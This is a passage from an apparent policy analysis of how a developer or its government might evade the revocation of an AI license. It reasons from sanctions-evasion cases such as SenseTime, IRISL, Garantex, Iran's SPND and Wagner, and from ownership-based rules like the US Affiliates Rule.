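In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed Beijing SenseTime, part of a Chinese group known for facial recognition, over the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Two years later the group applied to sell shares in Hong Kong. It told investors that the restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime, and cited a legal opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. On that reading, the group did not have to found a new company to avoid the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* noted that most people had understood the listing more broadly.

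Beijing SenseTime, the listed company, was one of the group's subsidiaries. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which parts of the business belonged to it and which to its sister companies. If the sister companies held the important contracts and computers, the listing restricted little. The Commerce Department told Axios that it continually reviews whether to add more parties to the list.

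In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in another company in the group, SenseTime Group Limited. The group's lawyers read this order narrowly too, arguing in SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* that it covered only securities of the named company, a wholly owned subsidiary with no publicly traded securities. SenseTime postponed its share sale, excluded American investors, and completed it before the end of the month.

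This was a public legal argument, backed by a named law firm, and nobody has shown that SenseTime used its sister companies to obtain forbidden goods. For an AI regulator, the argument may be more troubling than a secret front company. Lab A could divide its work among several companies years before any violation, wait to see which one the regulator named, and continue with the rest. The regulator would have trouble calling any of them a successor entity, since they would all have existed before the violation.

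### Megaspeed and subsidiaries abroad

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centers with Nvidia chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the firms were diverting, or would divert, advanced chips to unauthorized users. The rule contains no finding that any diversion took place, and IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes that the listing is not a criminal conviction.

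The rule gives "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai company. The alias is weak evidence of evasion, because Megaspeed had no earlier listing to escape. It probably reflects the company's history, since the New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company called 7Road two years earlier. Including the alias helps exporters recognize the company under either name.

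Another listed firm, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba denied any diversion, called the listing erroneous and promised to use all legal avenues to challenge it. Investigators in the United States and Singapore were still examining Megaspeed when the listing took effect.

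Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, put the company on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for sales records. Commerce added it to the Entity List 17 months later. Unlike a supplier, which can refuse a customer on suspicion, a government usually needs a case it can defend.

Subsidiaries abroad can also buy access to AI models lawfully. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list restricts what the Pentagon buys, so the subsidiaries were not evading any restriction. The case shows that a listing achieves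 little when it applies to a different activity from the one that worries the government.

### Ships under new names in Iran and North Korea

The older shipping cases provide far better evidence of evasion. In September 2008 the US Treasury sanctioned the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL), Iran's national carrier, for carrying cargo for the country's missile and nuclear programs. The sanctions covered 123 of its ships by name.

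By June 2010, 71 of those ships had new names, and the Treasury had to update its entries for them. It also added 27 ships that it linked to IRISL, along with several front companies, and accused IRISL of renaming and repainting ships to conceal who owned them. The New York Times examined the ownership records that month and found that 73 of the original 123 ships now belonged, on paper, to companies not on the American blacklist. In October 2010 the Treasury sanctioned another 37 front companies, in Germany, Malta and Cyprus.

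The front companies kept the ships sailing and preserved some of IRISL's trade, often with the same managers behind the new owners, but at a higher cost. In October 2009, Britain barred its financial firms from dealing with IRISL. This cut the line off from British insurers, and many ports refuse ships without adequate insurance.

North Korea's Ocean Maritime Management (OMM) reacted faster. In July 2013 Panama stopped one of the ships it operated, the *Chong Chon Gang*, and found Cuban weapons, including two fighter jets, under a cargo of sugar. On July 28, 2014, a committee of the UN Security Council froze OMM's assets. The panel of experts monitoring the sanctions reported in early 2015 that 13 of the 14 ships under OMM's control had since changed their registered owners and operators. Many of the new owners were companies with a single ship.

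OMM is a useful comparison for Lab A because its government defended it. Another ship, the *Mu Du Bong*, ran aground off Mexico two weeks before the UN listing. The UN panel concluded that OMM controlled it, and Mexico refused to let it leave. North Korean diplomats insisted that it was an ordinary commercial ship with no connection to OMM. Mexico could still hold the ship because it was in Mexican waters, but Lab A's data centers would be on its own government's territory.

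In March 2016, 19 months after listing OMM, the Security Council dealt with the remaining fleet by listing 31 ships directly instead of pursuing their owners on paper. It removed four of them later that month at China's request. Listing the ships solved part of the naming problem, since a ship keeps the same permanent number whatever its owner calls it. But the removals show that a council member could still bargain over which assets belonged to the sanctioned company.

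### Garantex and Grinex

The fastest documented succession is that of Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange that operated mainly from Russia and owned little besides software, customer accounts and money. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, accusing it of handling money for ransomware gangs and drug markets, but it kept trading under its own name for almost three more years. On March 6, 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web addresses and servers and froze more than $26 million of its cryptocurrency.

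Garantex's customers were soon trading on another exchange, Grinex, which its founders had registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, about three months before the seizure. The Treasury sanctioned Grinex on August 14, 2025, 161 days after the seizure. By then Grinex had handled billions of dollars in transactions. The Treasury said that Garantex employees had created Grinex and moved customers' deposits there, and that Grinex had advertised itself as a response to the sanctions on Garantex and the freezing of its customers' funds.

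The evidence of purpose is unusually good because the successor advertised it. The Treasury's conclusions, like its findings about IRISL, are those of a sanctions authority, which can rely on intelligence and needs less proof than a criminal court. But the staff, customers and deposits all support its conclusions about the successor.

Garantex did not need a successor while sanctions only discouraged others from dealing with it. It used one when it lost its servers, so stronger enforcement of an AI license may produce more successors. Its successor, Grinex, existed before the servers were seized, so a regulator who looked only at companies founded after a revocation would have missed it. Lab A's government would probably have at least as much warning as Garantex had, since it would know about the inspections.

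However, an exchange is easier to rebuild than an AI developer. Grinex could rent new servers and copy the account records, but a successor to Lab A would also need tens of thousands of chips.

### Spyware vendors

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has tried to map the whole commercial spyware industry. Its Mythical Beasts project traces the companies, investors and people behind this software, which governments buy to break into phones. The project's first report, in 2024, covered 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 were spyware vendors, and the others included 36 subsidiaries, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. The project's data now run from 1992 to 2024.

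The Atlantic Council found that vendors often changed their names and set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions at home, a practice it calls jurisdiction hopping. For example, the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The Atlantic Council also found that cross-border investment made the real owners hard to trace, and that founders and staff resurfaced at new companies.

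Another Israeli vendor, Candiru, shows why the motive for a name change can be unclear. Between 2017 and 2020 its registered name changed four times, from Candiru to DF Associates, Grindavik Solutions, Taveta and then Saito Tech. The changes came before the United States put the company on the Entity List in November 2021, so it was not escaping that listing, although it may well have been avoiding attention. The Commerce Department included all five names in the entry, and a renamed company is fairly easy to catch once somebody has compiled its history.

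The Atlantic Council argues, as a lesson for AI, that controls built only around named companies and countries already lag behind the market. It recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors. The comparison with spyware is reasonable for companies that sell access to AI models but weaker for companies that train them, because a frontier developer cannot move 100,000 chips abroad unnoticed the way a small spyware team can move its laptops.

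### Cases missing from the record

All of these cases are public because someone noticed them. A successor with new owners, a new name and an unremarkable history might never appear in a UN report or a Treasury press release. The known cases may therefore be the clumsy ones, and successors may typically go undetected for longer than in those cases, which exclude any successor not yet found.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies that close after a blacklisting and never return are rarely written about. QuaDream reportedly shut down in April 2023, days after researchers exposed its spyware, and other firms have presumably ended more quietly. Without a count of every sanctioned organization, including those that gave up, these cases can show that succession is possible and sometimes quick, but not how often it happens. The trucking data are better in this respect because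 the GAO screened all new applicants, not just the notorious ones.

A penalty can be useful even when the firm manages to return. IRISL lost its British insurers, and Garantex lost its servers and millions of dollars. A penalty that makes a dangerous project smaller, or delays it by a year, may be worth imposing if other developers use the time to improve safety. It is hard to tell from these cases how much smaller the penalties made each operation, because the sources give the number of renamed ships and new companies more often than they compare cargo, trade or research before and after.

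### How long it took

The delays are more informative, and they suggest that a regulator might act too late against a successor to Lab A. The Treasury took 161 days after the seizure to sanction Grinex. If Lab A's successor kept both data centers running for that long, it could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the rate assumed earlier, enough for 55 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Security Council took 19 months to list OMM's ships. In that time, the successor could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twice the level at which both Miotti and Aguirre would ban training outright.

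The delays in the table run from the restriction on the original organization unless it gives another starting point.

| Organization | What changed | What stayed the same | When the successor appeared | When authorities listed it | Evidence of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | New subsidiary | Owner, some managers, line of business | After 39 days | Not by December 2025 | None public |
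| Biren | Two new subsidiaries | Owner, line of business | After the October 2023 rule, exact dates unclear | Not within about 18 months | None public |
| SenseTime | Nothing; it read the listing narrowly | The whole group | Sister companies already existed | Investment ban on another group company after 26 months | None public |
| Megaspeed | Nothing; the listing includes an alias | The legal person | No known successor | Two to three years after the investigation began | US government alleges a risk |
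| IRISL | Names of 71 ships, paper owners of 73 | The ships and, largely, their managers | Within 21 months | After 21 to 25 months | US Treasury findings |
| OMM | Registered owners and operators of 13 ships | The ships | Within about 6 months | Ships listed after 19 months | UN panel findings |
| Garantex | Name, company, country of registration | Staff, customers, deposits | Registered 3 months before the seizure | 5 months after the seizure | US Treasury findings, Grinex's own advertising |
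| Candiru | Name, four times | The legal person | All names predate the listing | First listed in November 2021, under all five names | None for the listing |

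## Moving the work into a ministry or military institute

A new company leaves records because it needs a registration, an owner and a bank account. Reporters used records of this kind to trace IRISL's ships. A government can move Lab A into a military institute without creating such records, because a defense minister can set up a department by signing an order, which can be secret.

The state also has powers that a company's owners lack. It can assign officers and civil servants to the project and put heavy pressure on everyone else. Once it classifies the work, an employee who describes it to a foreign inspector commits a crime. It can fund the project from a part of the defense budget that parliament never sees itemized. If inspectors ask to visit, the government can reply that the site holds military secrets, and this will often be true, because the institute may well design weapons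 there too.

Some obstacles remain. The state fund owns only 60 percent of Lab A, so the government would have to buy out or expropriate the other investors, who might complain in public. Foreign researchers would be unlikely to get security clearances. But the data centers could stay where they are, with soldiers replacing the company guards.

### Military exemptions in AI rules

A military institute also falls outside most of the AI rules that governments have written so far. The third paragraph of *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU amended the article in 2026 and kept this wording. *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly because defense policy is subject to public international law, which currently contains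 no AI license.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so the law still applies to a system that the police also use. A supplier that sold to both the army and the police would have to build two versions, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out, and the military-only version might not be worth the expense. The article also notes that the EU's Court of Justice had earlier allowed national security exceptions only for purely governmental activity, so a future ruling could narrow this exemption. Such a ruling might help against a defense contractor, but it would do little against an institute that is part of the army.

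Lab A might not need the military exemption. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that research and development before a model's release is also exempt. The law's duties for general-purpose models start when a developer places a model on the market, which an institute that trained a model for its own military use would probably never do.

Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention excludes national defense and lets its members exclude national security. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes systems used solely for either purpose. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 is limited to non-military matters. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to an institute that keeps its model in-house. Many other countries impose few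 obligations in the first place. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that, of the twenty jurisdictions it covers, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Governments made these exemptions because they wrote most of the rules to protect consumers and citizens, and few would have signed a treaty that opened their weapons laboratories to foreigners. But if an international license copied the exemptions, Lab A's government could evade a revocation by moving the laboratory into an exempt ministry or military institute.

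### Iran's AMAD Plan and SPND

Iran's nuclear weapons program is the best-documented case of a state closing a forbidden project and keeping parts of it in other state bodies. Unlike Lab A's work, the program was already military when Iran closed it, and it had no license to revoke because Iran had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, investigated the work for more than a decade. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) traces the work to a Physics Research Centre in the late 1980s. In the early 2000s it became a set of projects called the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In late 2003, when the IAEA was already asking questions, Iran's leaders ordered a halt. According to the IAEA's information,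 the staff fully documented their work, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of it. Iran denied that AMAD had existed.

The IAEA's findings show how unevenly the work ended. Some of them rest on information from member states, which Iran disputed.

| Work | Up to late 2003 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Management | One structure suited to coordinating the work | Some activities, but no coordinated effort |
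| Computer models of a nuclear device | Yes | Resumed between 2005 and 2009, incomplete and fragmented |
| Neutron source to start the chain reaction | Reported experiments | A reported four-year project from about 2006, which Iran denied |
| Uranium processing outside declared sites | Early work with a flawed design | Reportedly stopped |
| Fitting a warhead to the Shahab 3 missile | Detailed studies in 2002 and 2003 | No further information |

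The IAEA concluded that the work had never advanced beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of weapons-related activity after 2009.

In February 2011, Fakhrizadeh founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials SPND, according to a US State Department announcement reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*. Mohammadreza Giveh's *SPND Legal and Budget Analysis* (2024) dates SPND's start to 2010 and adds that many staff from the old AMAD program moved there with Fakhrizadeh. The United States had sanctioned him personally in July 2008, but he still founded SPND. After attackers killed him in November 2020, SPND continued under two successive directors from the Revolutionary Guard.

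The United States sanctioned SPND on August 29, 2014, about three and a half years after Fakhrizadeh founded it. In March 2019 it also sanctioned 14 people and 17 organizations (14 research groups and three companies). By then, SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people. One of those sanctioned, Mansur Asgari, had managed explosives projects under AMAD and later headed SPND's research and technology department. One of the companies, Paradise Medical Pioneers, made steels and polymers for SPND, and Fakhrizadeh and other senior SPND officials held positions in it.

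The United States was still adding SPND companies to its sanctions list eleven years after it listed the parent. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iran Firm for Chemical Weapons Research* covers an SPND subsidiary sanctioned in December 2020. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025) names SPND's director, four other people and a front company that had arranged for Iranian nuclear experts to travel to Russia. The department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025) gives a modest aim for an earlier round that year, which was to "delay and degrade" SPND's ability to do weapons research.

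The continuity of leader and staff is well established, but experts disagree about whether a weapons program continued. In 2018 Israel revealed that it had taken a large archive of AMAD documents from a Tehran warehouse. In *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security interprets them as a plan to split AMAD into covert and overt parts, with the overt part at universities and research institutes. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, maintain that the effort continued after 2003 in a smaller, better-hidden form. They cite the IAEA's finding that Iran kept nuclear material or equipment from the old program at a warehouse from 2009 to 2018. In the same report, the IAEA found no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared program, a point the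 Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls critical.

Both accounts could be largely right if Iran kept the team, the records and some equipment together without running a weapons project. An AI license would need a rule for this situation, because a government could obey a revocation for years while keeping Lab A's researchers in one institute and the weights in a safe, and then restart within weeks.

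In April 2024 Iran's parliament gave SPND a legal basis for the first time. Giveh reports that the law exempts SPND from the national audit office, has the armed forces' General Staff set its research topics, and allows it to found companies. SPND's published budget is less than 1 percent of defense spending, yet it includes more than half of the military's "exclusive" funds, which bypass parliament's normal allocation. The published budget grew more slowly than inflation in 2024, and Giveh suspects that the government had moved money off the books, but the figures would look the same if it had cut SPND's funding.

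### Wagner and the Africa Corps

Russia's treatment of the Wagner group is closer to Lab A's fourth move, because a nominally private organization ended up largely inside a ministry. Wagner, a mercenary company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries while Russian officials denied that it worked for the state.

In June 2023 Russia's defense ministry ordered volunteer units in Ukraine to sign contracts with it by July 1. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, and on June 23 he began an armed mutiny. His forces came within about 200 kilometers of Moscow before he called it off. Until then, the Russian state had kept Wagner, a force of tens of thousands, officially separate from itself. Days later President Vladimir Putin said that the state had fully financed Wagner, with about 86 billion rubles (roughly $1 billion) going to pay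 and bonuses in the previous year.

The ministry took over Wagner's equipment quickly, saying by July 12 that it had received more than 2,000 pieces of military hardware and about 2,500 tons of ammunition. Moving the fighters took longer. Putin let them choose between signing with the ministry, going home and moving to Belarus. Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died in a plane crash that August, and by the end of the year the ministry was recruiting for a new force, the Africa Corps.

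The Africa Corps sent troops to Burkina Faso and Niger in early 2024. Wagner announced its departure from Mali only in June 2025. Reuters then reported, based on online chats among Russian mercenaries, that 70 to 80 percent of the Africa Corps had served in Wagner. Chats are weak evidence for an exact figure, but if it is roughly right, the Africa Corps would pass the majority test that the NLRB applied to Fall River.

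The ministry had more trouble with Wagner's business. Prigozhin had combined soldiers with mining, trading and propaganda companies, and he had personal relationships with African leaders. In the Central African Republic, where Wagner had received mineral rights, its men were still in place two years after Prigozhin's death. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Moscow was pressing the country's government to accept the Africa Corps and pay in cash, but that the government preferred Wagner. Analysts have also described the Africa Corps as more cautious than Wagner, doing more training and guarding and less fighting.

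Russia absorbed Wagner because its leader had become a threat, not because anyone had revoked a license, so it had reasons to break up parts of the organization that Lab A's government would want to preserve. The case still suggests that people and commercial relationships may not follow the equipment. Frontier researchers may be especially likely to leave, because they have better offers abroad than most mercenaries do.

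### China's National University of Defense Technology

Foreign governments that cannot enter a military institute can still restrict exports to it, as the US did with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university in Changsha. NUDT built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, with tens of thousands of Intel chips. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put NUDT and three supercomputing centers on the Entity List, saying it believed such machines were used for nuclear weapons work.

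Intel could then no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade. NUDT designed its own accelerator chip instead, and the upgraded machine appeared in the public rankings in 2018 with nearly twice its former speed. The listing seems to have delayed the university by a couple of years and required a large engineering effort. It also gave NUDT a strong reason to develop Chinese chips, which made later restrictions less effective.

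In June 2019, more than four years after the listing, the Commerce Department revised the entry to cover additional names and addresses. The aliases include Hunan Guofang Keji University (*guofang keji* is Chinese for "defense technology") and the less obviously military Central South CAD Center. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in 2018 that NUDT scientists working abroad had described themselves as staff of the "Changsha Institute of Technology", the kind of civilian name a military institute needs when it wants foreign parts or foreign colleagues.

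A military institute can also use a company. Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin with close ties to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), had its processors made in Taiwan until the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in April 2021. The Washington Post reported that month that Phytium chips powered a computer used in Chinese research on hypersonic missiles. Phytium had operated unlisted for more than six years after NUDT was listed.

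### The argument that the military route defeats any license

A skeptic of AI licensing could use these cases to argue that revocation is futile against a determined state. The argument has four premises:

1. The state wants the capability enough to pay for the move.
2. It can move the people, chips and models without ruining them.
3. The military institute lies outside the rules.
4. Other states cannot see the work there, or cannot prove it.

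If all four premises are true, revocation changes little except who employs the researchers. The argument is strong against a license that binds only companies, but it goes too far as an argument against licensing in general. The drafters of a treaty can decide whether its rules cover the institute, and the other premises are only partly true.

How much the state wants the capability depends on why it backs Lab A. Iran supported Fakhrizadeh's organizations through years of sanctions, and Russia was willing to take over Wagner's costs in Africa. A government that wants AI for its army might do the same. But many governments support AI developers in the hope of exports, tax revenue and a productive economy, and a secret institute can provide few of these. It would lose Lab A's foreign customers and could not serve domestic ones openly without revealing that the work had continued. The treasury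 would have to replace the lost revenue every year, as well as the money private investors would have put in.

Staff are harder to move than weights or chips. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. Lab A's researchers would have less freedom to protest, but those with savings and foreign contacts could leave before the order came. SPND has 1,500 employees, so a state can staff such an organization anyway, at least with people who have few alternatives abroad.

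Secrecy also creates a risk, because it limits how many people know the most important details. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* argues that Iran's secret know-how could be lost when the few people who held it died. An AI developer is probably less exposed to this risk than a weapons program because it can store more of its knowledge in code and weights, but its best engineers also know things that nobody has written down.

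A military institute would also have trouble finding suppliers. Military status exempts it from many AI rules but subjects it to the strictest trade rules. After a revocation, the institute could use Lab A's 100,000 chips for years, but it would have to buy replacements through front companies or from domestic makers. NUDT lost time but did well with its own chip because China has a large semiconductor industry. Few other states could do the same.

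Treaties can cover militaries. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, and its inspectors have watched soldiers destroy their own stockpiles. The IAEA's director general eventually visited Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Scher and colleagues propose limits on AI training that exempt no one, and would use intelligence agencies, power consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections on demand to find hidden chips. The difficulty is political, because the governments that would have to sign such a treaty have written military exemptions into nearly all their other AI rules.

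A right to inspect can still fail in practice. In February 2012, the IAEA first asked to see a location at Parchin where it suspected Iran had installed a steel chamber in 2000 for explosive tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. Satellite images then showed workers covering the main building, replacing its walls, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When the director general got inside in September 2015, he found no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but the IAEA's samples did not support this. Iran also refused to discuss some of its computer modeling because of its conventional military uses. In the 43 months between the request and the visit, Lab A's chips could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations at the rate assumed earlier, more than four times the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training.

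Yet Iran did not keep its secret. In 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at a site that Iran had cleaned out in 2004. The documents made available from the archive were only a fifth of what Iranian officials had stored, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents*, but they were enough for a detailed account of the work. Computation leaves no particles, so an AI inspector would depend more on documents, defectors and the data centers themselves. Like AMAD, Lab A's successor could not continue its work without keeping files that prove the work took place.

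Other states can also act on less than full proof. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared sites. DW reported that Iran immediately responded by announcing another enrichment site. UN sanctions returned that September. Iran had still not remedied the breach when the board adopted its resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. An AI treaty could likewise treat a refused inspection as grounds for penalties.

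Iran also suffered military attacks. Iran International's *Israeli airstrikes hit SPND building in Tehran* (2025) reports a strike in June 2025, and its *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) reports the death of SPND's head of research in March 2026. These attacks were part of wider wars, so they don't show what the consequences of discovery alone would be. The bombing also did not clearly end the work. The Jerusalem Post cites an Israeli military statement that Iran had made new progress on weapons development after the 2025 strikes, though Israel was attacking Iran at the time.

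The government would also lose its best excuse if inspectors found Lab A's weights in its army. It could blame rogue managers if the weights were in a private company, but international law treats an army's acts as the state's own. Having to admit responsibility may not deter a state that expects little punishment. Russia denied its connection with Wagner for years, then openly put its defense ministry in charge of the Africa Corps. Britain sanctioned the new force in November 2024, about a year after recruitment began, but it was still taking over from Wagner in Mali the following summer.

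## Binding the firm and its owners

The obvious holder of an AI license is the firm that trains the models. If that firm loses its license, related firms keep theirs unless a rule extends the penalty to them. Sanctions and export control authorities use two such rules. An ownership test extends a restriction to any firm in which restricted parties hold a set share, usually 50 percent. A control test extends it to any firm that a restricted party can direct, whatever the shareholding. The United States adopted an ownership test for the Entity List in 2025 and suspended it six weeks later. Britain uses both tests, and its courts have struggled to apply the control test to companies linked to a state.

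### The Entity List before and after September 2025

Until September 2025, a firm's listing on the Entity List did not cover "legally distinct" affiliates. Even a wholly owned subsidiary was not covered if it was separately incorporated, unless the Commerce Department listed it too. The listing did cover a branch in the same country, even one that traded under another name, because a branch has no legal existence of its own.

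Front companies were a partial exception. According to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), any company acting as an agent or front for a listed firm is probably violating export law, whoever owns it. That would cover a trading firm that bought chips for Lab A, but not a sister company that bought chips for its own use to continue Lab A's research.

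The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. It automatically restricted any foreign company in which listed parties together held at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. BIS gave its reasons in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Under the old standard, a listed firm could found new companies and use them to deceive exporters. BIS then had to find each one and publish another rule to list it, and the firm could found more. BIS copied the 50 percent figure from the Treasury, which had long applied it to its own sanctions, so many exporters already knew how to check for it.

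BIS acknowledged the added burden on exporters, who could no longer rely on a published list of names and would have to investigate who owned each customer. The bureau expected only 245 additional license applications a year, but that figure probably understates the effect, because an exporter who gives up on a doubtful customer files no application.

Under the rule, an exporter that sold to an affiliate half-owned by a listed firm was liable even if it did not know about the ownership. If the exporter knew that a listed firm owned part of a customer but could not discover how much, it had to determine the size of the stake, apply for a license or find an exemption before shipping. BIS also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control as a red flag. A red flag requires the exporter to inquire further before selling but does not forbid the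 sale.

An AI regulator could apply the same principle more easily than BIS can. An exporter has to investigate a customer who may not cooperate, whereas a developer has to apply to the regulator for a license, and the regulator could refuse any applicant whose owners it cannot identify.

### Counting the shares

The Affiliates Rule uses simple arithmetic, but some of its results are surprising. In these examples, A and B are listed firms, and everyone else is unlisted.

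| Ownership | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 30 percent of X, and B owns 25 percent | 30 + 25 = 55 percent | X is restricted, although neither A nor B owns half |
| A owns 50 percent of X, and X owns 50 percent of Y | All of X's 50 percent, because X is itself restricted | X and Y are both restricted |
| A cuts its stake in X from 50 to 49 percent | 49 percent | X is unrestricted, with a red flag |
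| A owns 49 percent of X, and X owns all of Y | Nothing in Y, because X is unrestricted | X and Y are both unrestricted |

In the chain of two 50 percent holdings, A has an economic interest of only 25 percent in Y. The rule still covers Y, because A's half ownership makes X restricted, and X's half ownership then makes Y restricted. This is sensible if half ownership usually gives effective control, since A can then direct Y through X. But in the last row the rule does not cover Y, even though A's economic interest in it is 49 percent, almost twice as much.

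A firm near the threshold can therefore escape the rule if its listed owners sell a small stake. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that the rule does not cover a company that listed parties control without owning half of it. BIS could still list such a company by name, but the rule was meant to reduce that kind of case-by-case work. The owner of a wholly owned subsidiary would have to give up more. To cut its stake in its Zhejiang subsidiary to 49 percent, Zhipu would have to transfer shares representing about 230 million of the 450 million yuan of paid-in capital, although the buyer could be friendly.

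BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. A 25 percent threshold would make evasion harder, since the listed firm would have to give up more of the company. But it would also restrict many companies in which a listed firm was only a passive investor.

### Lab A's subsidiary and its sister company

Suppose an international regime applied the Affiliates Rule to AI licenses. If Lab A opened a wholly owned subsidiary, the revocation of Lab A's license would apply to the subsidiary from its first day. A regulator would not have to compare the two companies' staff, as it would under the successor doctrines of labor law.

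Lab A's government could respond by having the state fund buy 51 percent of the subsidiary, leaving Lab A with 49 percent. The subsidiary would then escape the revocation, even though the state's total economic interest in it would have increased. The fund owns 60 percent of Lab A, so it had a 60 percent interest in the subsidiary when Lab A owned all of it. After the purchase, the fund's interest would be 51 percent plus 60 percent of 49 percent, or 80.4 percent.

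The sister company escapes the restriction even without this maneuver. Lab A owns none of it, so a rule based on Lab A's shareholdings would not cover it even with a 1 percent threshold. Ownership tests of this kind extend restrictions only from an owner to the companies it owns. The Affiliates Rule advised exporters to be cautious with the parent of a listed firm, but it did not restrict the parent or the parent's other companies.

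The regulator could start from the state fund instead. If BIS put the fund on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would cover Lab A, the sister company and every other company at least half owned by the fund, which might include a railway, a bank and a chain of hospitals. BIS could exclude particular affiliates, and companies could apply for exclusion. But BIS would have to exclude every harmless company, and until it did, the listing would be a serious economic attack on the country.

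Much of this difficulty arises because the Entity List can cut a company off from a wide range of American goods, so a listed hospital might lose its scanners. Revoking an AI license would only stop a company from training or running frontier models. The fund's railway and hospitals could still buy AI services from licensed developers, so the effect on them would be small. An international regime could therefore extend revocation to every company with the same controlling owner, but only for frontier AI work, whereas extending Entity List restrictions that widely would do too much harm for BIS to adopt such a rule.

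The European Commission took a similar approach in 2016, when it reviewed a nuclear power venture between the French utility EDF and the Chinese state company CGN. It had to decide whether to count only CGN's revenue or also that of other companies owned by the Chinese state. It concluded that the Chinese agency supervising them could coordinate their decisions, at least in energy, so it counted the state energy companies together. It did not have to decide whether China's state airlines and steelmakers belonged to the same group. EDF and CGN had less reason to contest the finding than Lab A would have, because it only gave the Commission jurisdiction over the deal, which the Commission then approved.

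A common-owner rule would still be unfair if the state fund already owned a second AI developer with its own staff and a good safety record. Revoking that developer's license too would punish people who had done nothing wrong, although it might encourage the fund to supervise all its laboratories better. A milder rule would let the second developer keep its license but forbid it to take over Lab A's researchers, chips or models without approval. Any company the fund created after inspectors began investigating would have to prove it was independent of Lab A before receiving a license.

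American export law already has a procedure that could reach a sister company. BIS can issue a denial order, which withdraws a party's export privileges, often for violating the rules. This is closer to revocation than an Entity List entry. BIS did not extend the Affiliates Rule to denial orders because they have a separate "related persons" procedure. To prevent evasion, this procedure lets BIS apply an order to anyone connected with the original party through ownership, control, a position of responsibility, affiliation or other business ties, including people and companies that become connected later. BIS must first notify them and let them respond.

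The related-persons procedure does not depend on a fixed ownership percentage, so the state fund could not avoid it by adjusting shareholdings. It is slower than an automatic rule because BIS has to identify each company and hear its objections. A license could combine the two, with automatic revocation for subsidiaries and a hearing for sister companies.

### The suspension of the Affiliates Rule

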